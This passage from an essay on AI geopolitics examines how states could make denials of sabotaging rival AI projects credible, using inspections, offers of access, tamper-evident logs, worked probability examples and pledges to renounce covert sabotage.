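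Inspections could correct errors about a rival's progress and indirectly make false alarms less likely. If B has just confirmed that A's project is harmless, B has less reason to sabotage it, and A should consider sabotage less probable when a run fails. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let states stop a project together. A state with an agreed way to stop a dangerous run would have less need to corrupt it secretly. But hackers would have an obvious reason to target the switch, and an accidental shutdown could start the kind of dispute the switch was meant to prevent.

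Inspectors who check for dangerous projects may also find weaknesses. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe this as a general objection to arms control, since openness can reveal vulnerabilities to an adversary. Inspecting a rival's cooling system, for example, would help a state that has threatened sabotage prepare to carry it out.

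### What makes a denial credible

Suppose A asks B whether it sabotaged the run, and B says no. If A is 34% sure that B is guilty, as in the example of the suspicious login, and expects 99% of innocent states and 95% of guilty ones to deny it, the denial should lower A's estimate only to about 33%. An answer is strong evidence of innocence only if a guilty state would find it much harder to give than an innocent state would.

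An offer of access could meet that test. Suppose 30% of innocent states would let outside investigators examine the servers involved, but only 3% of guilty ones would. If B makes the offer, A's estimate should fall from 34% to 5%. If B refuses, the estimate should rise only to 42%, because most innocent states would also refuse, to protect other secrets on those servers from the accuser's intelligence agencies. The investigators would also need some say in which servers they examined, or a guilty state could show them the wrong ones. Spain's proposal to let impartial experts judge the loss of the Maine was a strong offer of this kind.

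B could instead supply facts that A can check. If B's engineers recognised A's symptoms as signs of a known bug in shared software, A could reproduce the bug on its own machines without having to trust B. This would probably be the best defence an accused state could offer, because it would give A a tested explanation other than sabotage.

A state's denials are also more credible if it has a record of admitting responsibility. If states like B confess half the time when they are guilty, a denial lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is responsible from 34% to 21%. A government could build such a record by promptly reporting accidents caused by its own companies' AI agents. But a government that denies only some incidents, as Trump did with Iran's failed rockets in 2019, can make its silence about the others look suspicious.

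### Openness and vulnerability

Many of these measures require sharing information that would also help a saboteur. A detailed fault history can show a rival that a developer's runs often fail by accident, which makes an accusation less likely and an innocent explanation easier to believe. It also shows which parts fail most, how many extra failures would go unnoticed and how long engineers take to find faults, and it may reveal how far the project has advanced.

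Developers can limit the damage from disclosing faults by publishing only totals, or by waiting until they have replaced the equipment. Inspectors can also ask a narrower question. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which a 1987 treaty banned. AI has no comparable test that both sides would accept.

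A tamper-evident log offers a partial solution. The developer could publish only the log's newest hash each day, without revealing anything useful about its faults. In a dispute, it could show selected entries to a neutral expert, who could confirm that nobody had changed them since the hash was published. The hash can't prove that the entries were true or complete. An accused state would find it harder to clear itself this way, because it would have to record its own hackers' work, and their agency could leave some operations out of the log.

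### Renouncing covert sabotage

A state could reduce suspicion before a failure happens by giving up covert sabotage of AI projects, whereas better logs and hotlines deal with suspicion afterward. In the login example, a declared threat raised the probability of sabotage from 1% to 34% with no change in the evidence. A promise that the other side fully believed would have a broader effect than any improvement in chip testing, because it would undo that increase for every later failure, including those that nobody could ever explain.

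An obvious objection to a promise not to commit sabotage is that nobody could verify it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Fujimoto and Benz say the convention is hard to verify partly because the same research can serve peaceful and military purposes. Covert sabotage presents a similar difficulty because preparations for it can look like ordinary spying. If the sabotage were then mistaken for an accidental fault, the broken promise might never be discovered.

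Even an unverified promise can still have some value. If A thinks B's promise is only 50% likely to be sincere, A's initial estimate of sabotage falls from 5% to about 2.6%, and the suspicious login then raises it to 21% instead of 34%. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither country would steal business secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye saw far fewer Chinese intrusions by mid-2016, although the decline had begun before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. Victims could at least detect some of those thefts. Lowering the estimate of sabotage is also risky, because a developer that trusts an insincere promise will miss more attacks.

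Supporters of MAIM would object that the promise removes one of the milder ways to stop a dangerous project and leaves cyberattacks and missiles as options. In response, a state could renounce only secret sabotage and reserve the right to disable a project openly, after a warning. It would lose deniability, and its rival would have more time to prepare. But it would have a practical reason to keep its word, since any unexplained failure traced back to it would make its next denial or warning harder to believe.
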